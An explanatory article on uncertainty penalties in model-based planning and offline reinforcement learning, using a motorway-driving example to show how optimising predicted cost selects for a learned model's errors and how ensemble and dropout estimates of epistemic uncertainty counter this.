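# Uncertainty penalties in model-based planning and policy learning: why optimising a cost without them can fail

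## Controlling a system through a learned model of it

In model-based control, a controller tries candidate actions on a model of the system and carries out those with the best predicted result. Engineers once derived such models from physics, but now they often fit them to recorded data, usually with a neural network. A learned model lets a controller test thousands of manoeuvres without running the real machine. However, some of the model's predictions are wrong, and a controller that picks the actions with the best predicted results tends to pick ones for which the model is wrong. One remedy is to add an uncertainty penalty to the cost of the task. The penalty grows where the model's predictions rest on little data.

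The example throughout is a car on a busy motorway. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a controller for this case from 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage of an American highway.

The *state* $s_t$ describes the situation at time $t$. Henaff and colleagues use a small overhead image of the lanes and surrounding cars, together with the controlled car's position and velocity. The *action* $a_t$ is what the controller decides, which here is how much to accelerate or brake and how far to change the steering angle. The *task cost* $C(s)$ measures how bad a state is. Theirs has two parts. The proximity cost rises as the car gets closer to others, with a safe distance that increases with speed, and the lane cost, weighted at 0.2, measures how far the car overlaps the lane markings.

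The *learned model* $f_\theta$ predicts the next state from a state and an action; $\theta$ denotes its adjustable numbers, or weights. Much of the literature calls it a *world model*. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Some world models predict camera images. A *latent* world model uses an encoder, a network that compresses the observation into a shorter list of numbers, and predicts how that list will change.

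### The quantity to minimise

One prediction covers one step. To look further ahead, the controller feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*, and its number of steps $T$ is the *horizon*. Starting from a real state $\hat s_0 = s_0$, with hats marking predictions, the controller looks for actions that solve

$$\min \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} C(\hat s_i), \qquad \hat s_{i+1} = f_\theta(\hat s_i, a_i).$$

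This is the unpenalised objective. The model predicts every state in the sum, so the real road affects the objective only through $s_0$ and what the model learned from its data.

For example, a car might follow a lorry at a distance of 40 metres and close on it by 5 metres every second. Each step lasts one second, and the cost of a state is the number of metres by which the gap falls short of 20. If the car holds its speed, an accurate model predicts gaps of 35, 30 and 25 metres over the first three steps. With $T=3$ the total cost is therefore zero, and braking seems unnecessary. With $T=8$ the rollout continues until the gap is zero, and the last four steps add costs of 5, 10, 15 and 20, a total of 50. Any plan that brakes in time has a lower total cost.

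So a planner with a short horizon may not detect a danger until it is too late to respond. But errors can accumulate over a long rollout, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, because each step's input includes the previous step's errors.

Control engineers usually minimise a cost $C(s)$, while researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act from a score, usually maximise a reward $r(s) = -C(s)$. Adding a penalty $\lambda U$ to the cost, where $U$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight, is therefore the same as subtracting $\lambda U$ from the reward. Reinforcement-learning formulas also tend to multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below one, so that later steps count for less.

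### Training a policy or searching for a plan

There are two common ways to minimise the sum. One is to train a *policy* $\pi_\psi$, a function (here a neural network with weights $\psi$) that maps the current state to an action. Henaff and colleagues start from a recorded sequence of states, use the policy to compute an action and the model to predict the next state, and repeat this for $T$ steps. They then compute how a small change in each weight would change the total cost, and adjust the weights to lower it.

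This works because every link in the chain is differentiable. Write $D_i$ for the derivative of the predicted state $\hat s_i$ with respect to the policy's weights. The first state is given, so $D_0 = 0$, and the chain rule yields

$$D_{i+1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} D_i + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s} D_i + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \psi}\right).$$

The first term includes the effect of earlier changes, since a car that braked a second ago is now in a different place. The bracket is the change in the current action, which arises partly because the policy receives a different state and partly because its weights have changed. The gradient of the whole objective is $\sum_i \nabla C(\hat s_i)^\top D_i$, where $\nabla C$ is the slope of the cost. In the lorry example, this gradient includes the effect of the decision to brake at step one on the cost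 of a collision at step eight. The calculation depends on the slopes of the model, $\partial f/\partial s$ and $\partial f/\partial a$, as well as on its outputs.

Henaff and colleagues' model also takes a random vector as input, because the same state and action can lead to different futures (the driver ahead may or may not change lanes). Drawing a new vector at each step produces different plausible rollouts, and the policy has to do well across them.

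During optimisation, gradients pass through the model, but its weights stay fixed because the optimiser could otherwise lower the predicted cost by making the model more optimistic. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the corresponding point for rewards, that updating a model to maximise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it more accurate.

The alternative is a *planner*, which trains no policy and searches over action sequences at the moment of acting. A crude planner draws a few hundred random sequences, rolls each one out and keeps the cheapest; better ones refine the promising candidates or follow gradients with respect to the actions themselves. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set out the standard procedure, *model predictive control*:

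1. Measure the current state.
2. Find the sequence of $T$ actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out only the first action and discard the rest.
4. Measure again and replan from the new state.

Discarding most of each plan lets the controller respond to feedback. If the lorry brakes unexpectedly, the next plan starts from the new gap. The method developed in chemical engineering in the 1970s, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to finish one optimisation before the next was due. Gammelli and colleagues also warn about short horizons, using the example of a car that brakes too late because its plan ended before the obstacle. The usual remedy is a terminal cost, an extra term on the last predicted state that represents the costs beyond the horizon.

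A policy is computed in advance and then reacts quickly, whereas a planner must compute at every step but can take on a new task cost without retraining. Both, however, minimise a sum of costs over predicted states. Replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating beyond one planning horizon, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about untried actions, because the next plan uses the same model.

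*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that comma.ai trained inside a learned model of this kind and then deployed in a driver-assistance system. This deployment is evidence that the simulated training is practical, but not much evidence about the objective above, because the policy imitates human driving and does not minimise a task cost.

### What the data settle and what they leave open

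Fitting the model is the easy part to describe. The data are transitions: a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Henaff and colleagues had about two million of them. In the basic recipe that Gammelli and colleagues give, training adjusts $\theta$ to make the squared prediction error small over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,\,a,\,s') \in \mathcal D} \left\| f_\theta(s,a) - s' \right\|^2 .$$

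The sum runs only over recorded transitions. If a state and action resemble many recorded ones, those examples tightly constrain the network's prediction, but no term in the sum constrains the prediction for a pair unlike any of them (an *out-of-distribution* pair). Two networks can therefore fit the recordings equally well and give completely different predictions of what happens when the car swerves across three lanes at full speed. Henaff and colleagues call predictions outside the data arbitrary.

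The fitting method determines what a network predicts outside its training data, so these predictions may be arbitrary but they are not random. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on curved functions, using ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Almost as soon as the data ended, the predictions became straight lines along each direction leading away from the origin, whatever the true function did; a linear fit explained over 99 per cent of the variation. Xu and colleagues also proved the effect for very wide networks of two layers. With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the predictions far from the data level off too, as *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The designer's choice of unit therefore determines how the predictions behave where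 there are no data to constrain them.

Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues showed that ReLU networks recover a linear function if the training data cover every direction. But little about driving is linear. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a straight line continued from the edge of the data falls below the true curve. A network that extrapolated this way would predict too short a braking distance at speeds higher than any in its training data.

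Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern when the input is large, such as a photograph or a passage of text. Across eight datasets, as inputs grew less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant value, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. They did not test models of motion, but if a driving model behaved the same way, its prediction for a strange manoeuvre would move towards the average recorded outcome, which on a motorway is uneventful traffic. This prediction would not keep growing as a straight-line extrapolation can, but it would contain no more information about the manoeuvre. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are found by searching for inputs that make a network fail, and an optimiser looking for low-cost actions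 also searches over inputs.

Gaps in driving data are also uneven. Drivers avoid crashes, so recordings contain hardly any. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect on two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, using 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. Each model was given the camera view from half a second before impact and the path the car really took. Vista generated a collision in 9 per cent of the scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. In the other scenes, the generated car most often departed from the path it was given, for instance by slowing down. Sometimes the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van faded from view.

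The same team trained a third model on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident footage, and it generated the collision in 86 per cent of the scenes. Its training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users, so the accident footage may not fully explain the result. The model also generated false collisions in 8 per cent of harmless clips from the accident collection, compared with 2 per cent for the older models.

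These errors change decisions. In six trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, the team used Vista and the new model to predict the results of driving on and of braking, then scored both models' predictions with the same rule. Once the dummy had started to cross, the scores favoured braking in only 30 per cent of the test frames with Vista's predictions, but in all of them with the new model's.

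Suppose we use such a model in the lorry example, and every recorded driver eased off before the gap shrank to 20 metres. In the data, a small gap is then nearly always followed by a steady or growing one. The model might therefore predict that a car holding its speed will have gaps of 35, 30, 25 and 20 metres, then 21, 22, 23 and 24. The predicted cost over these eight steps is zero, but the true cost is 50. Holding speed looks as good as braking, and it would look better if the task cost were also lower for quicker journeys.

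### Fresh data and fixed data

In the *online* setting, the controller can collect more data. It controls the real system for a while, adds the new transitions to the dataset, refits the model, improves its policy or plans again, and then repeats the process. Researchers adopted this loop largely because it needs less real experience, since most of the practice takes place inside the model.

The loop also corrects predictions that are too optimistic. If the model wrongly predicts that holding speed behind the lorry incurs no cost, the controller holds its speed, the gap closes, and the dataset gains the transitions it lacked. After refitting, the model predicts a higher, more accurate cost. Henaff and colleagues describe the problem as naturally self-correcting in this setting, since the controller is likely to visit the states about which the model is too optimistic. The loop does not correct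 predictions that are too pessimistic in the same way. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe gap in the next lane is dangerous, the controller stays out of it and never collects the data that would correct the prediction.

A car, though, might have to crash to correct an error in its model. Henaff and colleagues consider situations where even one bad action is unacceptable but recordings of other people's actions are plentiful. This leads to the *offline* setting, in which the controller learns from a fixed dataset and cannot add to it. This setting is also common outside driving. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026), for example, fits a model of a soft robot once, holds it fixed, and trains the policy without using the hardware.

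Offline training does not correct the model's false prediction about the lorry. However long the policy trains, each rollout will return the same overoptimistic gap of 24 metres, because training changes the policy but not the model. The usual check of testing the model on held-back recordings misses the error too, because the drivers in those recordings also eased off behind lorries. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, adds that a policy trained offline will find and exploit the unreliable transitions, which makes the damage much larger than the model's average error would suggest.

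## Why minimising predicted cost favours the model's mistakes

A controller *exploits* its model when it chooses actions that look good only because the model mispredicts their results. Researchers can measure exploitation by comparing the model's predictions with the actual results. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained policies inside a learned model with no penalty, then ran them in the true environment, a physics simulator. They called a policy exploitative if the model had significantly overestimated its reward.

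In the lorry example, the model's mistake happened to favour holding speed. A mistake in the other direction would have made holding speed look dangerous, and the car would have braked. But exploitation happens much more than half the time a model is wrong, because minimising predicted cost favours actions whose cost the model underestimates.

### Selection among noisy predictions

Let $c(a)$ be the true cost of a plan $a$ and $\hat c(a)$ the cost that the model predicts. Then

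$$\hat c(a) = c(a) + \varepsilon(a),$$

where the error $\varepsilon(a)$ is negative if the model is too optimistic about the plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, analyse planners in this form. The argument adds two premises: errors tend to be larger for plans unlike the training data, and the optimiser keeps the plan with the lowest $\hat c$. A prediction can be low because the plan is cheap or because its error is negative. The lowest of many predictions usually owes something to both. The search therefore tends to keep errors in a plan's favour, and the largest of these belong to unfamiliar plans.

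Of these premises, only the one about unfamiliar plans is open to dispute. Lu, Ball and colleagues found that measures of a model's uncertainty correlated more strongly with its errors than with distance from the data, and that good measures could indicate low uncertainty far from any recorded data. A model can be accurate where it has no data, as a ReLU network is when the true function is linear. The premise describes only a tendency, but that is enough for the argument.

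The argument doesn't require a biased model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved the general result for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option that comes out on top will on average disappoint. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to costs. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^\circ$ the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

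$$c(a^*) - \hat c(a^*) \;\ge\; c(a^\circ) - \hat c(a^*) \;\ge\; c(a^\circ) - \hat c(a^\circ).$$

The first step holds because no plan has a lower true cost than $a^\circ$, and the second because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $a^*$. If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. On average, the chosen plan therefore costs at least as much as the model predicted, and usually more.

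Smith and Winkler calculated that if all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected disappointment is $0.56\sigma$ with two options, $0.85\sigma$ with three and $1.54\sigma$ with ten. It keeps growing slowly as options are added, but for $N$ options it stays below $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value. The reduction is smaller than the original paper reported, because some of its figures came from a faulty simulation, as Smith and Winkler explained in a 2007 correction. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported.

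Errors that all the plans share don't affect which plan is chosen. If the model overstates every plan's cost by 3, the ranking stays the same. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues gave several world models extra training, had each choose from fixed sets of plans, and ran every plan in a simulator. The training reduced prediction error by 23 per cent on each of two tasks. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, the models' choices improved enough to close half the gap to choosing with perfect foresight. Their choices didn't improve when the task was moving a cube, because the training had removed errors common to all the plans.

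### A worked example

Suppose a planner compares 200 plans. A hundred are familiar, each with a true cost of 10, and the model's errors in predicting their costs have a standard deviation of 1. The other hundred are unfamiliar and worse, each with a true cost of 15, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so the model is unbiased about both kinds of plan.

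The lowest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest predictions are therefore

$$10 - 2.51 \times 1 \approx 7.5 \quad\text{(familiar)}, \qquad 15 - 2.51 \times 5 \approx 2.5 \quad\text{(unfamiliar)}.$$

The planner picks an unfamiliar plan with a predicted cost of about 2.5 and an actual cost of 15. With new random errors each time, this happens in more than 99% of cases.

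Now add an uncertainty penalty of $\lambda$ times the standard deviation. The best familiar plan scores about $7.5 + \lambda$ and the best unfamiliar one about $2.5 + 5\lambda$, so the familiar plan wins on average once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.26. In general the threshold is

$$\lambda > m_N - \frac{15 - 10}{5 - 1} = m_N - 1.25,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ standard normal draws. The fraction is the true difference in cost divided by the difference in standard deviation, and it doesn't depend on how many plans the planner tries. But $m_N$ does. With 1,000 plans of each kind it is about 3.24, the lowest predictions fall to about 6.8 and −1.2, and $\lambda$ has to exceed about 1.99. With a million of each, it has to exceed about 3.6. (Negative costs make no sense on a motorway, so normal errors are plainly a simplification.)

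A more thorough search therefore needs a stronger penalty, and a penalty weight tuned with a weak optimiser may fail with a better one. Without a penalty, more search can be useless or even harmful. Jia and colleagues found that quadrupling the search did not lower the cost of the real outcomes when their models' errors were large.

The threshold of 1.26 only makes the two averages equal. At $\lambda = 2$, with 100 plans of each kind, the planner still chooses an unfamiliar plan about one time in ten, because the lowest predicted cost among the unfamiliar plans varies so much. Even with the penalty, the planner still underestimates the cost of familiar plans it chooses. The winning familiar plan has a predicted cost of about 7.5 and a true cost of 10, because the planner selected it from a hundred noisy predictions.

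The example overstates the problem compared with most real cases because it assumes independent errors. A network makes nearly the same error on two nearly identical plans, so a thousand small variations on one manoeuvre give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an error that makes a plan look better than it is. The example also assumes that the planner knows each standard deviation, which makes the problem look easier to correct than it is, since in practice the standard deviations have to be estimated.

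Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. They combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight, and choose the option with the best combined estimate. If the prior and the assumed noise are right, the curse disappears. In the example, someone who knew beforehand that unfamiliar plans cost about 15 would ignore a prediction of 2.5. Ben-Haim objects that these probabilities have to come from somewhere. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the standard deviation needs no prior, but it assumes that noisy options should be marked down whatever their true worth. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) describes a case where that is doubtful. Fewer poor children grow up in American neighbourhoods with high economic mobility, so estimates of mobility are noisier there. Penalising noise would count against some of the best places.

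### Does the optimiser seek out uncertainty?

The unpenalised objective contains no term for uncertainty, so a state's unpredictability does not in itself make the optimiser more or less likely to choose it. It is therefore wrong to say, in a literal sense, that an unpenalised optimiser explores unpredictable states.

Small changes to the example show that the planner chooses unfamiliar plans because they have the largest favourable errors, not because it is drawn to uncertainty. With only one plan of each kind, it picks the unfamiliar one about one time in six and otherwise makes the right choice. A planner drawn to uncertainty would favour the unfamiliar plan here too, but this one does so only when there are many plans to choose from. If the planner looked for the *highest* predicted cost instead, it would again choose an unfamiliar plan, because the highest prediction is about 27.5 for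 those plans and 12.5 for the familiar ones. And if the model overestimated the cost of every unfamiliar plan by 30, a planner minimising cost would almost never choose one, however uncertain those predictions were.

An agent that seeks the unpredictable behaves differently from one that minimises cost. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one about an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red. Its designer rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. After leaving the starting room, it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Unlike this agent, a car controller is rewarded only for low cost.

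If the driver ahead changes lanes at random, the next state is unpredictable, but a model trained on enough recordings can still predict the average cost correctly, which leaves the optimiser no error to exploit. A model can also be wrong where its measured uncertainty is low. An optimiser will find that error as readily as any other, and a penalty on measured uncertainty will not stop it. The penalty works only to the extent that measured uncertainty is high where the model underestimates cost.

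Good average accuracy does not protect against selection either. The model in the example is right on average about both kinds of plan. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about organisations that use a fitted model to decide whom to treat and then use the same model to estimate the benefit. A model that is accurate overall may overestimate the outcome for a small group of cases, and the optimiser will select that group.

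### How errors grow along a rollout

The example gave each plan a single error, but in a rollout errors accumulate from step to step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the damage. Suppose the model's error in one step is never more than $\delta$, and the true system never moves two states apart by more than a factor $L$ in one step. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps of the same actions. The true dynamics can stretch the existing gap to at most $L e_k$, and the model then adds a fresh error of at most $\delta$:

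$$e_{k+1} \le L\, e_k + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

How quickly the limit grows with the number of steps depends on $L$. With a one-step error of 10 centimetres and $L = 1$, the limit is 1 metre after 10 steps and 3 metres after 30. If $L = 1.2$, it is 2.6 metres after 10 steps and about 118 metres after 30. If $L = 0.8$, so that the system's own dynamics bring nearby states closer together, the error never exceeds half a metre. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), $L$ is likely to be above one in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot makes and breaks contact with objects.

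These are worst cases, and how fast error actually grows varies between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models on simple simulated physics. One, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short horizons, but its error then grew exponentially, while the error of the other three grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, error even fell at long horizons, probably because the object came to rest.

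Compounding differs from exploitation in that it happens for any sequence of actions, even a random one, and the resulting state may look better or worse than the true one. But it makes exploitation easier. In a longer rollout, errors vary more between plans, and the optimiser has more plans to choose from. With only two options per step, there are about a thousand 10-step sequences and about a billion 30-step ones. The limit above also requires the one-step error to stay below $\delta$ in every state the rollout visits. An error rate measured on the recordings no longer applies once the accumulated error, or the optimiser, has taken the rollout away from the data. *WoVR* (2026), on training robot policies inside a video model, describes rollouts that drift until they show a success that would not have happened, and the policy then learns to produce more of them.

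A short horizon can limit this problem, but it can also make the planner miss dangers such as the lorry. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual reward on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences, which it attributes to the short horizon and to replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured a larger gap in a navigation task. The predicted reward exceeded what the plans later earned by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. Selection explains only part of this gap, because the value estimate is also optimistic by design. The same experiment found nearly the same optimism in planners that follow the model's gradients as in those that try random variations, although the former were suspected of exploiting the model more.

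### A controller trained in a learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with neural networks. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 games is above 750.

They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. A small controller with 1,088 weights then learned entirely inside the imitation, using an evolutionary method that tries many variants of the weights and builds on those that keep the player alive longest.

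In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imaginary monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement does this in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give the same explanation as above, that such a policy reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that their controller had access to the predictive network's internal state, much like a player who can read the game engine's memory, and that this helped it find movements that manipulated the model.

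Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to use randomness in the simulated game. The network predicts a probability distribution over next states, and a *temperature* $\tau$ sets how varied the samples from it are. At $\tau = 1$ the samples follow the predicted distribution, at low values they are nearly always likely outcomes, and at high values unlikely outcomes become more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The table gives average survival and its spread between games.

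| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the learned game and slightly worse than random actions in the real one. The first row, at a temperature of 0.10, is poor evidence that optimisation selects for the model's mistakes. The imaginary monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the player does, so any controller would score well and none could learn to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the controller moved.

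Raising the temperature made the learned game more random and closed the gap between the controller's scores in the learned and real games. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. A trick that relies on the model responding in one exact way stops working when the response varies. Raising the temperature further made the learned game too hard to learn from, and the real score fell.

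Raising the temperature amplifies whatever randomness the network predicts, in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike, so it doesn't specifically penalise epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of data. It adds no penalty for entering states that the recordings don't cover, and it adds little variety where the network's predictions are confident but wrong. It penalises fragile plans, which include many exploits but also some sound manoeuvres. The best temperature was also found by comparing scores in the real game, and those scores aren't available when a controller must learn from fixed data.

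The problem also occurs in much larger systems. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a ten-character battle game. Further training inside the model reduced the policy's real win rate to nearly zero within a few updates, at every learning rate tried, even though the policy appeared to improve steadily there. Kills and deaths in the real game also fell, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model was well calibrated on its training data, but in games the policy played, it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as actually fell. Similarly, Henaff and colleagues found that driving control did substantially worse without the uncertainty penalty than with it.

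### Failures that look similar

A badly specified cost causes a different failure, in which the plan's real cost is as low as the model predicted but people don't want the result. For example, if the task cost counts only distance to other cars and overlap with lane markings, a car can keep the cost low and still miss its exit. Executing the plan distinguishes this failure from model exploitation, where the real cost is higher than predicted. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction between flawed objectives and flawed environments, and class the vanishing fireballs with flawed environments. Giving the model more data or penalising its uncertainty does not fix a flawed objective.

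Policies that imitate recorded drivers also end up in unfamiliar states. An imitator makes a small steering error and drifts to a position that few recorded drivers were in. It has few examples to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. These errors build up on the real road, during execution, and no optimiser selects them for their low predicted cost.

Over-optimising a learned reward is the most closely related problem. If the cost function is itself a network, fitted for example to people's ratings, the same selection argument applies, and the optimiser will tend to find states that the network rates too favourably. This can happen even when the model of the car's motion is perfectly accurate. A penalty based only on the motion model's uncertainty would then not account for the error, because the relevant uncertainty is in the cost.

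## Kinds of uncertainty and how they are estimated

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons, and only one of them gives an optimiser errors to exploit.

Suppose the car comes to an exit road that no camera has recorded. The road is empty, so the same steering angle produces almost the same path every time. But the model has no examples of this road, so it can't reliably predict that path. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a day of recording there would remove most of it.

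Now suppose the car is on a busy stretch where the cameras have recorded thousands of merges. The model has learned that the driver ahead changes lanes about one time in five, but it can't predict what this driver will do, and more recordings wouldn't help. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. It depends partly on what the model observes. Henaff and colleagues' images show other cars as plain rectangles, so a lane change that a human driver would expect from an indicator light is effectively random for their model.

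A penalty meant to stop the optimiser from exploiting model errors should use epistemic uncertainty, because randomness alone creates no errors to exploit. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty would keep the car away from other traffic without making the model's predictions more reliable.

### Splitting the variance

To separate the two kinds, a designer needs many plausible models instead of one. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$. Like the driving model, it also takes a random input, $z$. They split the variance of a single predicted number, and Henaff and colleagues wrote the same identity for a whole predicted state:

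$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{cov}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\hat s \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{cov}_z(\hat s \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

To compute the first term, we average the prediction over many values of $z$ for each set of weights, then take the spread of those averages. This measures how far plausible models differ about what happens on average. The second term is the spread that $z$ causes within each model, averaged over the models. More data shrinks the first term because fewer models remain plausible, but it doesn't shrink the second.

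Depeweg and colleagues also showed why the first term is the relevant one for exploitation. Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$. The model's bias at that step is the difference between the true expected cost and the predicted one. If the true system is itself a draw $\theta_{\text{true}}$ from the distribution over weights, the expected squared bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \theta_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}[c_t]\big)^2\Big] = \operatorname{var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \theta]\big),$$

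which is the epistemic variance of the cost. The result depends on the assumption that the truth is among the models that the designer considers plausible.

They tested this on two simulators, using fixed data that covered little of the state space. On a benchmark modelled on industrial plants, policies trained without a penalty had high bias and high real costs. Penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between the two, and adding an aleatoric penalty made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, however, the best policies were also trained with a heavy penalty on noise, because turbulence strongly affects the average cost in the noisy regions. Preventing exploitation is therefore not a good reason to avoid randomness, though a designer may have others.

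### Computing an estimate

Henaff and colleagues need only one network. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's hidden units, and each selection, or mask, gives a slightly different model. They run the same state, action and random vector through $K$ masks and add up the variances of the outputs:

$$U = \sum_j \operatorname{var}_k\big(f_{\theta_k}(s,a,z)_j\big).$$

Here $j$ indexes the components of the predicted state. Because $z$ is the same for every mask, only the differences between models contribute, so $U$ approximates the sum of the epistemic variances. $U$ is also differentiable, so training can backpropagate its gradient to the policy.

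Most other methods use an ensemble of $N$ separately trained networks. Each network predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the disagreement between the means, where $\bar\mu$ is their average:

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \mu_i - \bar\mu \rVert^2 .$$

MOReL, an offline method from 2020, uses the largest difference between any two means, $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$. A third choice ignores the means and takes the largest predicted standard deviation, $\max_i\lVert\sigma_i\rVert$. The *pooled* standard deviation treats the whole ensemble as one distribution, whose variance is

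$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2\big) - \bar\mu^2 .$$

This equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, so it adds the two kinds of uncertainty together.

Suppose three models predict how many metres of clear road the car will have ahead in two seconds. On the empty, unrecorded exit they predict 20, 30 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 1. On the busy, well-recorded stretch they predict 29, 30 and 31, each with a standard deviation of 8. For the exit, the disagreement is $(10^2+0^2+10^2)/3 \approx 66.7$, with a square root of about 8.2, and the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+66.7}\approx 8.2$. For the busy stretch, the square root of the disagreement is about 0.8 and the pooled standard deviation is about 8.0.

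| Estimate, in metres | Empty, unrecorded exit | Busy, recorded stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between means (square root) | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 20 | 2 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 1 | 8 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The two measures of disagreement are high only for the exit, where the model lacks data. The pooled standard deviation is nearly the same for both roads. The largest predicted standard deviation is higher for the motorway, so a penalty based on it would wrongly steer the car onto the exit.

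Whether disagreement counts as epistemic also depends on how the designer uses the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares deploying one member, without knowing which is best, with deploying the average of all the members. In the first case, disagreement is uncertainty about the choice of model. In the second, there is no model to choose, so the same disagreement becomes part of the average's own spread. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases.

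### What MOPO penalises

MOPO, one of the best-known offline methods, uses the largest predicted standard deviation as its penalty. Its theoretical guarantee requires a penalty that bounds the model's true error, which is unknown in practice. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) chose the predicted standard deviation in the hope of capturing both kinds of uncertainty, and acknowledged that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

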